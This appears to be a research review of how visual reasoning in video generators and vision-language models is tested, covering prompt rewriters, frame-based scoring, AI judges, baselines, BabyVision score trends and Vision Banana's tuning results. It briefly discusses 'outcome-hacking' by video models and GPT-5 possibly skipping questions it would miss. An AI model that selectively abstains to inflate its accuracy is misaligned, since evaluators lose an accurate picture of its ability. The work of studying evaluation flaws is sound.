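The first step is to check whether the training data could have included examples of the task. When people say that nobody trained a model for a task, they usually mean that no developer made it a training goal. A model trained on web videos may still have seen people solve mazes on screen, or software colour in the objects in a photograph. Wiedemer and colleagues used a program to generate their rectangular mazes at random, so Veo 3 is very unlikely to have seen the same layouts. However, they took the picture for one puzzle, about water flowing through pipes into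 containers, from Reddit, where a solution may also have been available. Veo 3 solved that puzzle in half of its videos, but this is weaker evidence than solving a new maze.

One way to detect memorised answers is to change a problem's details but keep its structure. *Thinking with Video* (2025) replaced the numbers in mathematics problems given to Sora 2. Accuracy in the last frame was 75.7% on the original school-level problems and 78.4% on the new versions. On a harder set, it was 67% and 75%. Sora 2 had therefore not simply memorised the answers. It may still have been trained on many similar problems, which only a search of the training data could reveal.

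Alternatively, a language model may have solved the problem before the video model started. Sora 2's videos gave some reason to suspect this. Of 115 problems that it answered correctly in both picture and sound, only 14% of the written solutions were completely correct, and 43% were unreadable or contained faulty logic. The researchers could not control any prompt rewriter inside Sora 2, so they tested Wan 2.5, which lets users switch rewriting off.

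| Test | Wan 2.5, rewriter on | Wan 2.5, rewriter off |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.4% | 0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.1% | 0% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 47.0% | 2% |

These are scores for the last frame. The rewriter did almost all the reasoning, and the video model wrote out the result.

Prompt rewriting has a smaller but still large effect on visual puzzles. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* tested Wan 2.5 on *V-ReasonBench* (2025), a set of puzzles whose answers a judge can read from the last frame. Wan 2.5 scored 31.3 out of 100 without rewriting, 41.1 with its own rewriter and 51.2 with Vid-PRE, a rewriter the researchers trained to work out the solution and describe it. Vid-PRE also raised the open model Wan 2.2's score on the spatial puzzles from 1.3 to 36.3.

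These higher scores come from two models working together, one planning and the other drawing. That may be enough for a user, but a forecaster needs to know which model is improving. If a tester cannot switch off the prompt rewriter, the next best check is to give the picture and prompt to a language model alone, as Wiedemer and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Pro for three tasks. The result depends on the language model chosen, so Gemini's failure on a picture of a maze does not prove that every rewriter would fail.

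### Frames and judges

A generated video may show the right answer in one frame and the wrong one in the next. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore report two scores for Veo 3 on many tasks. The best-frame score uses whichever frame comes closest to the correct answer. It shows the most that Veo 3 achieved, but a user who does not know the answer cannot pick out that frame. The last-frame score avoids this problem but can be too low, because Veo 3 often keeps animating a scene after it has finished the task. A practical solution is to request a signal in the video, such as a red dot that lights up when the goal is reached.

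*Thinking with Video* shows how much a model's score can depend on how its answers are read from its videos. On one type of geometric puzzle, the last frame of Sora 2's video showed the right answer 56% of the time. Some videos ended in colour bars or a black screen, and taking the answer from frames throughout the video raised the score to 68%. Taking the most common answer across five videos read this way raised it to 90%.

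When a task has rules, judging a video model only by the last frame can make it seem much better than it is. Li, Gu and colleagues chose 50 problems in which the steps matter as much as the answer. Veo 3.1 solved 66% of them judged by the last frame, but only 30% judged by the whole video. For Sora 2, the figures were 70% and 24%. In some videos, an extra book appeared or the path went the wrong way before the correct ending. The researchers call this outcome-hacking, though it need not involve an intention to cheat, since a model can draw a plausible ending without a valid route to it.

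Their main benchmark accepts a video only if at least one sampled frame reaches the goal and every sampled frame obeys the rules. The score depends on how often frames are sampled. Veo 3.1 scored 28.2% with one frame every two seconds, 20.3% with one frame per second and 15.4% with two frames per second. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) instead scores the outcome and the process separately and reports the gap between them. Some tasks don't require checking the process. If the task is to outline a bowl, only the finished outline matters, but a maze solution is invalid if the marker went through a wall.

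The choice of judge can also change the result. Wiedemer and colleagues judged the videos in their 62-task survey themselves. Guo and colleagues defined good, moderate and bad results for each kind of problem, but applied the still-camera requirement more leniently because most models could not meet it. Both choices are defensible, but they leave room for generous scoring. A program that checks every move is more consistent, but it would reject valid solutions if it demanded one particular route. Newman and colleagues therefore accept any legal route to the goal.

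Many benchmarks use an AI model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* compared Gemini 3.0 Pro with three human experts on 200 videos and found rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.80 on five criteria. This agreement is good enough to compare models but leaves many errors on individual videos. The same Gemini model also helped produce the training examples for the rewriter Vid-PRE, so some of Vid-PRE's gains may reflect Gemini's scoring biases.

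Selecting videos with a weaker judge can give worse results than not selecting at all. In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used the video generator MiniMax-H3 to produce ten attempts at each maze and Qwen3-VL-8B to choose the best one. The chosen videos were valid 53.3% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a single video without selection.

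### New layouts, new wording and simple baselines

An ability should persist when details irrelevant to the task change, such as the wording of the prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten ways of asking Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern. Scores under the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points on familiar shapes and by 64 on random patterns. The best prompt was an instruction to reflect the pattern instantly along the central vertical axis. The worst prompt for shapes was a request for a timelapse of an artist drawing a symmetrical pattern.

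The score from the best prompt is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. Across all ten prompts, the median score was 26% on the shapes and 16% on the random patterns, while the best scores were 48% and 68%. Picking the best of ten prompts also slightly exaggerates performance, because its score probably owes something to luck on those particular pictures. A tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of pictures and measuring its score on another.

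Tests also need varied layouts. In Newman and colleagues' tests, the models solved no 10×10 mazes when the goal was in the far corner, but solved 41% when it was in a random position, which often allowed a shorter route. The claim that the models can solve 10×10 mazes would thus be false for the first set and partly true for the second. Splitting the results by route length shows why the scores differ.

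Comparing a model with a simple baseline can show that a high score means less than it seems. Ni and colleagues asked MiniMax-H3 to mark an object with certain features, or to leave the picture unchanged if there was no such object. It marked the right object in 96.2% of the pictures that contained one, but left only 0.6% of the other pictures unmarked, so its overall accuracy was 48.4%. A program that never marked anything would have scored 50%. Because MiniMax-H3 marked something in nearly every picture, a single video from it gave almost no indication of whether the object was present.

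Useful baselines include random guessing with the same number of attempts as the model, returning the picture unchanged, and moving in a straight line to the goal. A model that does not beat them has not shown the ability, even if its best videos look impressive.

### When a test misses a real capability

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when the test failed to elicit it. Wiedemer and colleagues distinguish performance, how well a model does on a particular test, from competence, its underlying ability to do the task. Someone who can add may fail an arithmetic test written in a language they cannot read.

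In the object search, for example, Ni and colleagues generated ten videos for each picture. If at least nine markers were close together, they accepted that position, and otherwise they concluded that the object was absent. This raised accuracy from 48.4% to 98.7% without any further training. The model nearly always drew a marker somewhere, so a single video could not show that the object was absent. Across ten videos, however, the markers landed in the same place when the object was there and scattered when it was not. The researchers supplied the rule that treats scattered markers as "absent", so 98.7% is the accuracy of the model and the rule together.

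Newman and colleagues got past the 12-step limit by splitting long mazes into stages. Their program examined many half-finished videos, completed the most promising ones and used the last frame of a successful video as the start of the next. Success on long mazes rose from 7% to 67%. They conclude that the models reason better than earlier tests suggested, which is partly right because the models had to generate every stage of the route themselves. But the program had the locations of the goal and the obstacles and discarded bad attempts, so it did some of the planning.

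### Is a measured score a lower bound?

Wiedemer and colleagues claim that their scores are a lower bound. This is correct if every counted success is genuine, since the best possible prompt must do at least as well as the best one tried so far.

But several of the problems above can inflate a model's score. Judging only the last frame more than doubled Veo 3.1's apparent success on the 50 problems in which the steps matter. A rewriter can supply the answer, ten attempts can include a lucky guess, and a prompt chosen because it did best on the test pictures may have done so by chance.

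A lower bound also applies only to the kind of material tested. Veo 3's score of 0.74 for colouring in objects came from photographs with one to three large objects, so it isn't a lower bound for the model's performance on photographs of crowded streets.

A tester can make failure count as evidence by deciding in advance how many prompts, attempts and aids to try. If the model still fails, either it lacks the ability or those methods can't bring it out. The pattern of errors is also evidence. Taking the most common answer from many attempts usually removes random errors, but not consistent ones, such as Veo 3's mistakes when reflecting and rotating objects.

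### A protocol for testers

The following procedure is for a video generator and a task with checkable rules, such as a maze. Most of it also works for image generators and vision-language models.

1. Before generating anything, write down the claim, the exact model version and date, and what counts as success. State whether the claim is that nobody trained the model for the task, that earlier models lacked the ability, or that it appeared suddenly.
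2. Write a program that creates new test pictures in several sizes and styles. Make 20 for choosing a prompt and 100 for the final score, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Include some with no solution. Ask the developer whether the training data contained the task, and record the answer or the lack of one.
3. Try ten prompts on the 20 practice pictures. Use the best prompt for the final score, and report the median of all ten as well.
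4. Switch off any prompt rewriter. If that is impossible, give the pictures and prompts to a strong language model alone, and credit any success to the whole system instead of the video model.
5. Generate ten videos for each of the 100 test pictures. Report the average success of a single video, the share of pictures solved at least once, and the number never solved. With the practice runs this takes about 1,200 videos, compared with the 8,000 that Wiedemer and colleagues generated for their mazes.
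6. Check every frame with a program. Where no program can judge, use at least two people who do not know which model made the video, and test any AI judge against them before relying on it.
7. Record partial progress, such as the number of legal moves before the first error and the remaining distance to the goal.
8. Score random guessing, an unchanged picture and a straight line to the goal in the same way.
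9. If the model fails, spend a fixed number of further videos on taking the most common answer, allowing longer videos and splitting the task into stages. Give a control the same number of videos and the same outside help, but let it choose at random.
10. Repeat the test on earlier models from the same developer. One earlier model is enough to test whether the ability is new. For a claim of suddenness, use at least four models in all, and check that the jump also appears in the partial-progress score from step 7.

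## How well do vision-language models see, and how fast are they improving?

Testers can mark most answers from vision-language models right or wrong without judging a generated picture. The models' scores have risen quickly but unevenly. On BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for children, the best model got half right in January 2026, while adults got 94%. By August, a model working from the picture alone had reached 66%, and models that could also write and run programs had come within four points of the adults. On some other visual tests, newer models have gained little or nothing.

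### BabyVision at its launch

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, set out to test visual skills that people develop before or alongside language. They drew up their list of skills from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The benchmark has 22 kinds of puzzle in four domains:

- Fine-grained discrimination (8 kinds), such as finding the odd one out or matching a figure to its shadow.
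- Visual tracking (5 kinds), such as following a line through a tangle or solving a maze.
- Spatial perception (5 kinds), such as counting the blocks in a stack or choosing how an object looks from another side.
- Visual pattern recognition (4 kinds), such as continuing a series in which a shape rotates.

The researchers started with about 100 example pictures and searched the internet for similar ones, finding some 4,000 candidates. They discarded pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators then wrote a question, an answer and a proof of the answer for each remaining picture, and two experts had to agree independently that the answer was clear. The final set has 388 questions. Only 135 are multiple choice, so with four options each, blind guessing would add only about 9 percentage points to a model's score.

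Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the whole set and got 94.1% right. The comparison with children is rough because they took a much shorter test, with 20 questions in one 45-minute lesson, and there were only 20 children in each age group (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from a single school population. On these 20 questions, most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro consistently scored above that level, and it trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points, or four questions.

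On the full set, the researchers ran each model three times at its highest reasoning setting and averaged the results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 34.4% and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 30.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, which is not far above what guessing could achieve. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 22.2%. No model matched the adults on any of the 22 kinds of puzzle, but the size of the gap varied a great deal:

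| Puzzle | Adults | Best of six commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Following curves through crossings | 100% | 83.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Continuing a rotation pattern | 100% | 70.0% (Doubao-1.8) |
| Choosing the view from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Connecting the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 31.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| Solving a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Finding two identical figures | 80.0% | 26.5% (Doubao-1.8) |
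| Counting blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to a "verbalization bottleneck". In their view, the models translate a picture into something like language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever words cannot express. This would preserve the fact that a red car is on a road but lose the exact curve of an edge. In one of their examples, tangled lines connect three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each line's route in words, but switched lines at a crossing and so swapped two of the bins.

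This explanation fits the experiment by Shahgir and colleagues, in which a model matched familiar shapes almost perfectly but often failed with squiggles that have no name. It fits some BabyVision results less well. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on following curves through crossings but only 13.2% on connecting the ends of tangled lines, although both tasks should be equally hard to put into words.

The researchers also adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which could draw their answers instead of describing them. All three generators scored zero on both mazes and tangled lines, the line-tracing tasks where drawing should have helped most if words were the main obstacle. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, scored 18.3% overall. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with vision-language models' scores, because the questions and the marking differ. Drawing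 a maze route also requires precision that a text answer does not. Still, the results are no evidence that avoiding words is enough.

### BabyVision scores since January

The newest scores come from the model card that Alibaba's Qwen team released with Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, and from *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's July announcement of a large open model. Both include scores for models that could use a code interpreter, which lets them write and run Python programs while working on a question.

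| Model | Scores published | Picture alone | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 14.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | 34.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 49.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | – | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | – | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | – | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | – | 90.5% |
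| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2026 | 12.6% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | August 2026 | 28.9% | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | August 2026 | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 65.7% | 85.6% |

Comparing scores across the two columns greatly exaggerates the progress. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% in January and GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% in July, but only GPT-5.5 had Python. Among models working from the picture alone, the best score rose from 49.7% to 65.7%, which narrowed the gap to adults from 44 points to 28. With Python, the gap is less than 4 points.

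Access to Python removed more than half of Qwen3.8-27B's errors. A program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two figures pixel by pixel or follow a line of one colour, which probably accounts for much of the gain. Qwen3.7-Plus started from almost the same score but gained less than 6 points with the tool. Someone who only needs the answer may not care whether a model looked or calculated, but calculation works best on puzzles with clean lines and flat colours, and a model that depends on it may do much worse with an untidy photograph.

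The gain from the picture alone may also not reflect better eyesight in general. Chen and colleagues released their questions in January, so later models may have trained on them or on similar puzzles. Staff at Alibaba and Moonshot AI co-wrote the BabyVision paper, so both companies knew about the test early. Qwen3.8-27B scored 37 points higher on BabyVision than Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same number of parameters. But it gained only 2 points on RealWorldQA, which tests perception in real-world scenes, and 3 on ERQA, which tests the visual understanding a robot needs. A general improvement in sight should have raised those scores by more, especially on ERQA, where the newer model got only 65.5% and so still had room to improve.

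PerceptionBench is Moonshot AI's own test of basic perception, and other developers are less likely to have trained for it. The best of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. There is no human score, so the model may have lost some of its points on questions that people also find hard.

BabyVision may soon be too easy to separate the best models when they can use Python. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which models' scores reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to stay hard for years.

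### Other visual benchmarks

Four other benchmarks cover spatial reasoning, memory for places, visibility and difficult multi-step questions. The SPACE and MindCube dates are the models' release dates, and the others are the dates of the published scores. A dash means the source gives no comparable figure.

| Benchmark | What an item asks | People | Earlier score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
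| BabyVision, picture alone | Match, trace, count or rotate shapes | 94.1% | 49.7%, Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026 | 65.7%, Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 |
| SPACE (a subset) | Solve a spatial reasoning problem | 88.9% | 43.8%, GPT-4o, May 2024 | 70.8%, GPT-5, August 2025 |
| MindCube | Remember and use the layout of a space | Above 59.7% | 38.8%, GPT-4o, May 2024 | 59.7%, GPT-5, August 2025 |
| Visibility test | Say whether an object is visible | – | 0.728, GPT-4o, March 2026 | 0.727, Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 |
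| ZeroBench, best of five attempts | Answer a hard question that takes several steps | – | – | 23%, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| ZeroBench with Python, best of five attempts | The same | – | – | 46%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |

The SPACE and MindCube scores come from *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which compares the vision of older models to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognise objects but not to count them or rotate them mentally. In the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the gap between models and people on SPACE shrank from 45 points to 18. Developers have released several generations of models since GPT-5, so the gap may now be much smaller.

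Khoja and Hiscott also describe IntPhys 2, a test from Meta in which a model watches a video and judges whether the events are physically possible. The best models in October 2025 did only slightly better than chance. That result is also a year old, but it is consistent with the trouble video generators have with collisions and support.

Newer models did not do better on the visibility test, which was previewed in March 2026 in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand What They Can See?* A typical item shows a cup behind a laptop and asks whether the cup is visible. Each of the 100 scenes has two versions with one important difference, and each question has two opposite forms, so a model that always says yes gets no advantage. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first among nine models, although GPT-4o is almost two years older.

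GPT-5's score on this test depends heavily on how unanswered questions are marked. It declined to answer 78 of 300 questions, often on the grounds that the image did not show enough. Counting those as errors, it scored 0.625, but it got 85% of the questions it answered right, the best result of any model. The preview attributes the unanswered questions to deliberate caution rather than a lack of ability. This may be partly true, but GPT-5 may also have skipped questions it would have got wrong, in which case 85% overstates its ability. The preview gives no human score, so its results can't be used to judge how far the models are from human performance.

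ZeroBench is the hardest test in the table. Its creators made the questions too difficult for the models of early 2025. The scores are pass@5, which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts is correct, so a user with one attempt would see fewer correct answers. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the questions, fewer than the 22% solved by the older GPT-5.5. Access to Python roughly doubled the scores of all five models that Moonshot AI lists, but even Claude Fable 5 still failed more than half the questions.

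### Using a computer screen

OSWorld-Verified is a more practical test, in which a model does tasks on a working computer, such as changing a setting or editing a file. The model looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. In Qwen's comparison, Qwen3.8-27B scored 84.3%, up from 63.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7%.

Claude Opus 4.6 scores only 12.6% on BabyVision in the same comparison, so a model can evidently operate a computer well without being able to trace a tangled line or match similar shapes. Screens are full of written labels, and buttons tend to be where people expect them, so a model can rely on reading and on its knowledge of software. It can also look at the next screenshot and correct a wrong click. High scores on screen use are therefore poor evidence of general visual capability, even though they are good evidence about office work.

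Scores for such tasks can be strict or partial. An agent that gets nine of ten spreadsheet cells right earns 0% under a strict score and 90% under a partial one. As with mazes, the choice affects how fast models seem to improve. On ClawEval-MM, a test of using tools with images and other media, Qwen3.8-27B passed 57.4% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, 14.8 points more than Qwen3.6-27B. Its average score across the attempts was 56.9, only 6.5 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B's. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has both a strict and a partial score. The partial score does not show how many tasks an agent finished and isn't comparable with the figures for OSWorld-Verified.

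### ARC-AGI and the input format

A high score on ARC-AGI shows that a model can find abstract rules, but it is not evidence that the model can see if the puzzles were given as text. A person taking the test sees pairs of grids made of coloured squares, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzle files store each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, and testers usually give language models those digits as text. A model with no visual encoder can take the test in this form.

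The same problem makes failures hard to interpret. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles after an engineer enlarged them without changing their logic. They take this as a sign that the models' weakness is perception rather than reasoning, since people would hardly notice the change. But they do not state whether the models received pictures or digits, and only a test with pictures could support their conclusion. If the models received digits, a larger grid is just a longer text, and the experiment shows a weakness in handling long inputs.

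A fairer test gives models the same problem in writing and in pictures. Khoja and Hiscott report one that used Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the candidate completes a pattern of shapes. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher with written descriptions than with the original pictures, enough to move them from worse than most people to better than most. The models could therefore do the reasoning once they had the right information. The comparison somewhat overstates how poorly the models see, because whoever wrote the descriptions had already decided which features of the shapes mattered.

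There is less evidence for ARC-style puzzles shown as pictures. In *Simple for Humans, but Not for AI*, a blogger showed one such puzzle to several chatbots. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, GPT-5.2 all misread the grid. Gemini 3 Pro read it correctly and found the rule, but applied it inconsistently and drew the wrong answer. A single puzzle is weak evidence, but the trial shows why it helps to score reading, reasoning and drawing separately.

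### Why do models see worse than they read?

One possible cause is a visual encoder that is too coarse. Experiments by Vohra and Xu and by Li and colleagues showed that encoders and connectors lose detail. The large gains from Python are consistent with this, since a program can recover detail by enlarging part of the picture. But coarse encoders cannot explain the whole gap. In the squiggle experiment, the model's internal representations contained the right answer much more often than its replies did. Qwen3.8-27B also more than doubled its predecessor's BabyVision score without tools, and Qwen describes the whole 3.8 series as built on the Qwen3.5 architecture. Qwen may have retrained the encoder, but it did not need a new basic design to achieve this gain.

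Another possible explanation is that models train mostly on text. This would explain why they do better on Raven's matrices when the puzzles are given in words, and why Qwen3.8-27B gets 90% on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, but 66% on BabyVision. Once a model has read the numbers and angles from a diagram, it can solve the rest of a mathematics problem as text. Some developers now mix in images on a large scale. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training on about 15 trillion tokens of text and visual material together, and claims that this improves both language and vision, but that training started from Kimi K2, an existing language model. Nobody has published a comparison of two leading models that differ only in their share of visual data, so the size of this effect is unknown.

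There is stronger evidence for a lack of developer effort. Visual ability does not simply come with general ability, because a model can be better at text and much worse at BabyVision. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 30.8% for Qwen3.8-27B, but it scored only 12.6% on BabyVision, compared with 65.7%. Qwen measured its competitor's scores itself, but Chen and colleagues had found a similar BabyVision score for Claude Opus 4.5. Model size does not explain the difference either. In the older Qwen3-VL family, going from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters raised the BabyVision score only from 13.1% to 22.2%, while Qwen3.8-27B did far better with 27 billion. What a developer chose to train for therefore seems to matter more than the size of the model. Such training may not carry over well to other visual tasks, since the gains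 on RealWorldQA and ERQA were small.

Finally, the human baseline may be unusually strong. People are exceptionally good at seeing, and BabyVision favours them further by using puzzles that children can do and leaving out any question on which two experts disagreed. The adults tested were also well educated. This makes an average model look worse than it would on a test that people find hard. But a strong baseline cannot explain why the same model does better when someone describes a picture in words, or why it misses a crossing that a child can follow.

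Developer priorities and a reliance on text probably account for most of the gap, while coarse encoders mostly hurt the perception of small details. These causes also reinforce each other. A company that cares mainly about coding and office work has little reason to pay for a finer encoder or more visual training if its model can already read a screen.

### Which skills have caught up?

Reading documents, charts and diagrams is the visual skill closest to being solved. Claude Fable 5 scored 93.5% on CharXiv, which asks questions about scientific charts, and 98.6% on MathVision, using Python for both. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 91.4% on OmniDocBench, a test of reading documents. These scores are near the maximum, but neither developer lists human scores for the tests, so the results don't show whether the models match people.

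Models that can write programs are now nearly as good as adults at matching, tracing and counting shapes, at least judging by their overall BabyVision scores. Neither developer reports its new scores by type of puzzle, so the remaining errors could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few skills, such as counting blocks. Without Python, models are still well below the adult level.

Spatial understanding has improved but remains weaker. The best ERQA score in Qwen's comparison was 69.8%, from Qwen3.7-Plus, and GPT-5 still scored 18 points below people on SPACE. Ramachandran and colleagues found the same weakness in older models. Progress is least evident in judging what is visible and in questions, like those in ZeroBench, that require several correct visual steps in a row. In judging what is visible, a 2024 model was still level with the best in March 2026.

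## What does a modest amount of vision-specific training achieve?

A modest amount of extra training can turn an image generator into a vision system that rivals specialist models on several standard tasks. The leading example is Vision Banana, which Google DeepMind presented in April 2026. It is unclear how much of its skill came from that training. The generator it was built from could already do at least one of the tasks well, whereas a small open generator did badly until it had trained on millions of examples. In both cases, most of the measured gains are on the tasks the developers trained for or on closely related ones.

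### How Vision Banana turns a picture into a measurement

Gabeur and colleagues continued training Nano Banana Pro on its original mix of image data, with a small share of vision tasks added: outlining objects, estimating depth and estimating surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces). The correct answer to each task is a picture, so the training method did not have to change. The model only had to learn to draw its answers in colours that a program can decode.

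Suppose the photograph shows a skateboarder and the instruction is to paint the skateboard pure yellow and everything else black.

1. The generator receives the photograph and the instruction, and draws a new picture with a flat yellow shape where the skateboard was.
2. A program compares each pixel with pure yellow, which is (255, 255, 0) in red, green and blue, and with black, which is (0, 0, 0). A slightly impure pixel of (250, 248, 9) is 12 units from yellow and 352 from black, so it counts as skateboard. A blurred edge pixel of (120, 118, 5) is 192 units from yellow and 168 from black, so it counts as background.
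3. The skateboard pixels form the mask. To score it, the program divides the number of pixels that the mask shares with the true outline by the number that lie in either. If the mask has 900 pixels, the true outline has 1,000 and they share 850, the overlap is 850/1,050, or 0.81.

For the street scenes in Cityscapes, the prompt lists 19 classes with a colour for each, and the score is the average overlap across the classes.

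Depth needs a more elaborate code because distances have no upper limit. Gabeur and colleagues first convert a distance of d metres into a number between 0 and 1:

f = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

A distance of one metre becomes 0.17, two metres 0.31, ten metres 0.75 and fifty metres 0.97. Most of the range therefore goes to nearby objects, where precision is most useful to a robot. Each number then sets a position on a fixed path through the colours from black to white. A program can reverse both steps to recover the distance in metres from any pixel's colour.

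### Vision Banana's results

For each benchmark, the table compares Vision Banana with the best models that trained on that benchmark's own data and the best models that did not. All scores are out of 100 except those for depth and surface normals. The depth score is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Task and benchmark | Vision Banana | Best rival without the benchmark's data | Best model trained on the benchmark's data |
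|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring street scenes by class (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMan-L) |
| Outlining a described object (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
| Outlining an object the question only implies (ReasonSeg) | 79.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.0 (LISA) |
| Outlining every object of one kind (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama 3.2) |
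| Depth in metres, average of four benchmarks | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) | – |
| Surface normals, average error on four benchmarks | 18.9° | 19.6° (Lotus-2) | – |

Vision Banana's clearest success is on Cityscapes, because it led by a sizeable margin without a helper. Specialist models trained on a benchmark's own data still did better on three of the first four tasks.

The leads in depth and surface normals are less secure because both depend on one benchmark, the indoor photographs of DIODE. Vision Banana scored 0.917 on depth there, compared with 0.838 for Depth Anything 3, which was better on two of the other three depth benchmarks. On surface normals, Lotus-2 was slightly better on all three of the other benchmarks, although it had trained on one of them. However, Vision Banana estimated depth without any information about the camera, which Depth Anything 3 uses. Vision Banana's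 weakest depth result was on nuScenes, a set of driving scenes outside the four-benchmark average, where it scored 0.643 and UniK3D, another specialist, scored 0.840.

Vision Banana's large lead on SA-Co/Gold owes more to Gemini than to Vision Banana itself. The benchmark essentially multiplies a score for outlining objects that are present by a score for judging whether they are present, and in most of its 168,000 questions the named object is absent. Gemini made that judgement for Vision Banana, with a score of 0.84. On outlining, Vision Banana scored 56.0 and DINO-X, an older specialist, scored 55.2. DINO-X scored only 21.3 overall because its presence score was 0.38. With Gemini's 0.84, it would have reached about 46, almost level with Vision Banana. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models would also benefit from being paired with a model like Gemini. The comparison on ReasonSeg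 is fairer, because although Gemini turned each indirect question into a plain description of the object for Vision Banana, SAM 3 had help from the same model.

The tuning did not noticeably worsen the model's image generation. Human judges preferred Vision Banana's pictures to Nano Banana Pro's in 53.5% of comparisons for generating pictures from text, and in 47.8% for editing existing pictures. Vision Banana still needs far more computation than a small specialist model, which limits its use on a robot or a phone. It also sometimes merges neighbouring objects or misses some in crowded scenes.

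### Was the ability already there?

Gabeur and colleagues think the tuning only unlocked abilities Nano Banana Pro already had, mainly because the share of vision data was small, none of it came from the benchmarks, and the model kept its ability to generate pictures.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Gabeur and colleagues describe the share only as "a very low ratio" and don't give the number of examples. A low ratio can still mean a lot of data, since 1% of 100 million training examples is a million. In their slides, they name two of the datasets, HyperSim and TartanAir, both made with computer graphics, and list the rest as internal. According to the paper, the labels for ordinary photographs came from Google's own models. Vision Banana may therefore have been taught partly by other vision systems, even if the examples were few.

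The paper also gives no benchmark scores for Nano Banana Pro before the tuning. Di, Wang and Xie (2026) provide part of this missing baseline in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* They gave image generators a photograph and a text prompt, such as "paint the target white and everything else black", and used a fixed program to convert the output to a mask. Untuned Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on ReasonSeg, compared with 62.5 for SAM 3 with a large Qwen model as its helper.

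Memorised training examples probably don't explain all of this. On drawings from manga comics, Nano Banana Pro scored 55.9, while the best specialist system scored 18.0. Few people have made detailed masks of manga, so Nano Banana Pro probably had little chance to learn this task directly. But Di and colleagues point out that nobody outside Google can check what its proprietary model was trained on. Their results show that Nano Banana Pro had the ability before Google tuned it into Vision Banana, but not whether the ability came from learning to draw, as Gabeur and colleagues believe, or from vision tasks in the original training data.

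Open models allow a more direct test. Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) tuned two versions of FLUX.2 Klein, an open image generator, on public data. They call the result *Open Vision Banana*, a name Lin and colleagues also use for their separate project with Qwen-Image. The table below gives scores on ReasonSeg for models that had not trained on its data.

| Generator and form of the question | Before tuning | After tuning |
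|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B, original question | 18.5 | 41.2 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B, question simplified by a language model | 24.1 | 67.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro, original question | 70.2 | – |
| Nano Banana Pro, question simplified by a language model | – | 79.3 (Vision Banana) |

Tuning and a helper together raised Nano Banana Pro's score by about 9 points at most, though the two scores come from different prompts and decoding methods. Tuning alone raised FLUX.2 Klein's score by 44 points when it was given simplified questions. It is reasonable to say that tuning unlocked an ability Nano Banana Pro already had, while FLUX.2 Klein, the smaller model, looks more like it learned the task. Once tuned, FLUX.2 Klein came close to the untuned Nano Banana Pro. This matters to forecasters who fine-tune small models to predict what larger ones will do.

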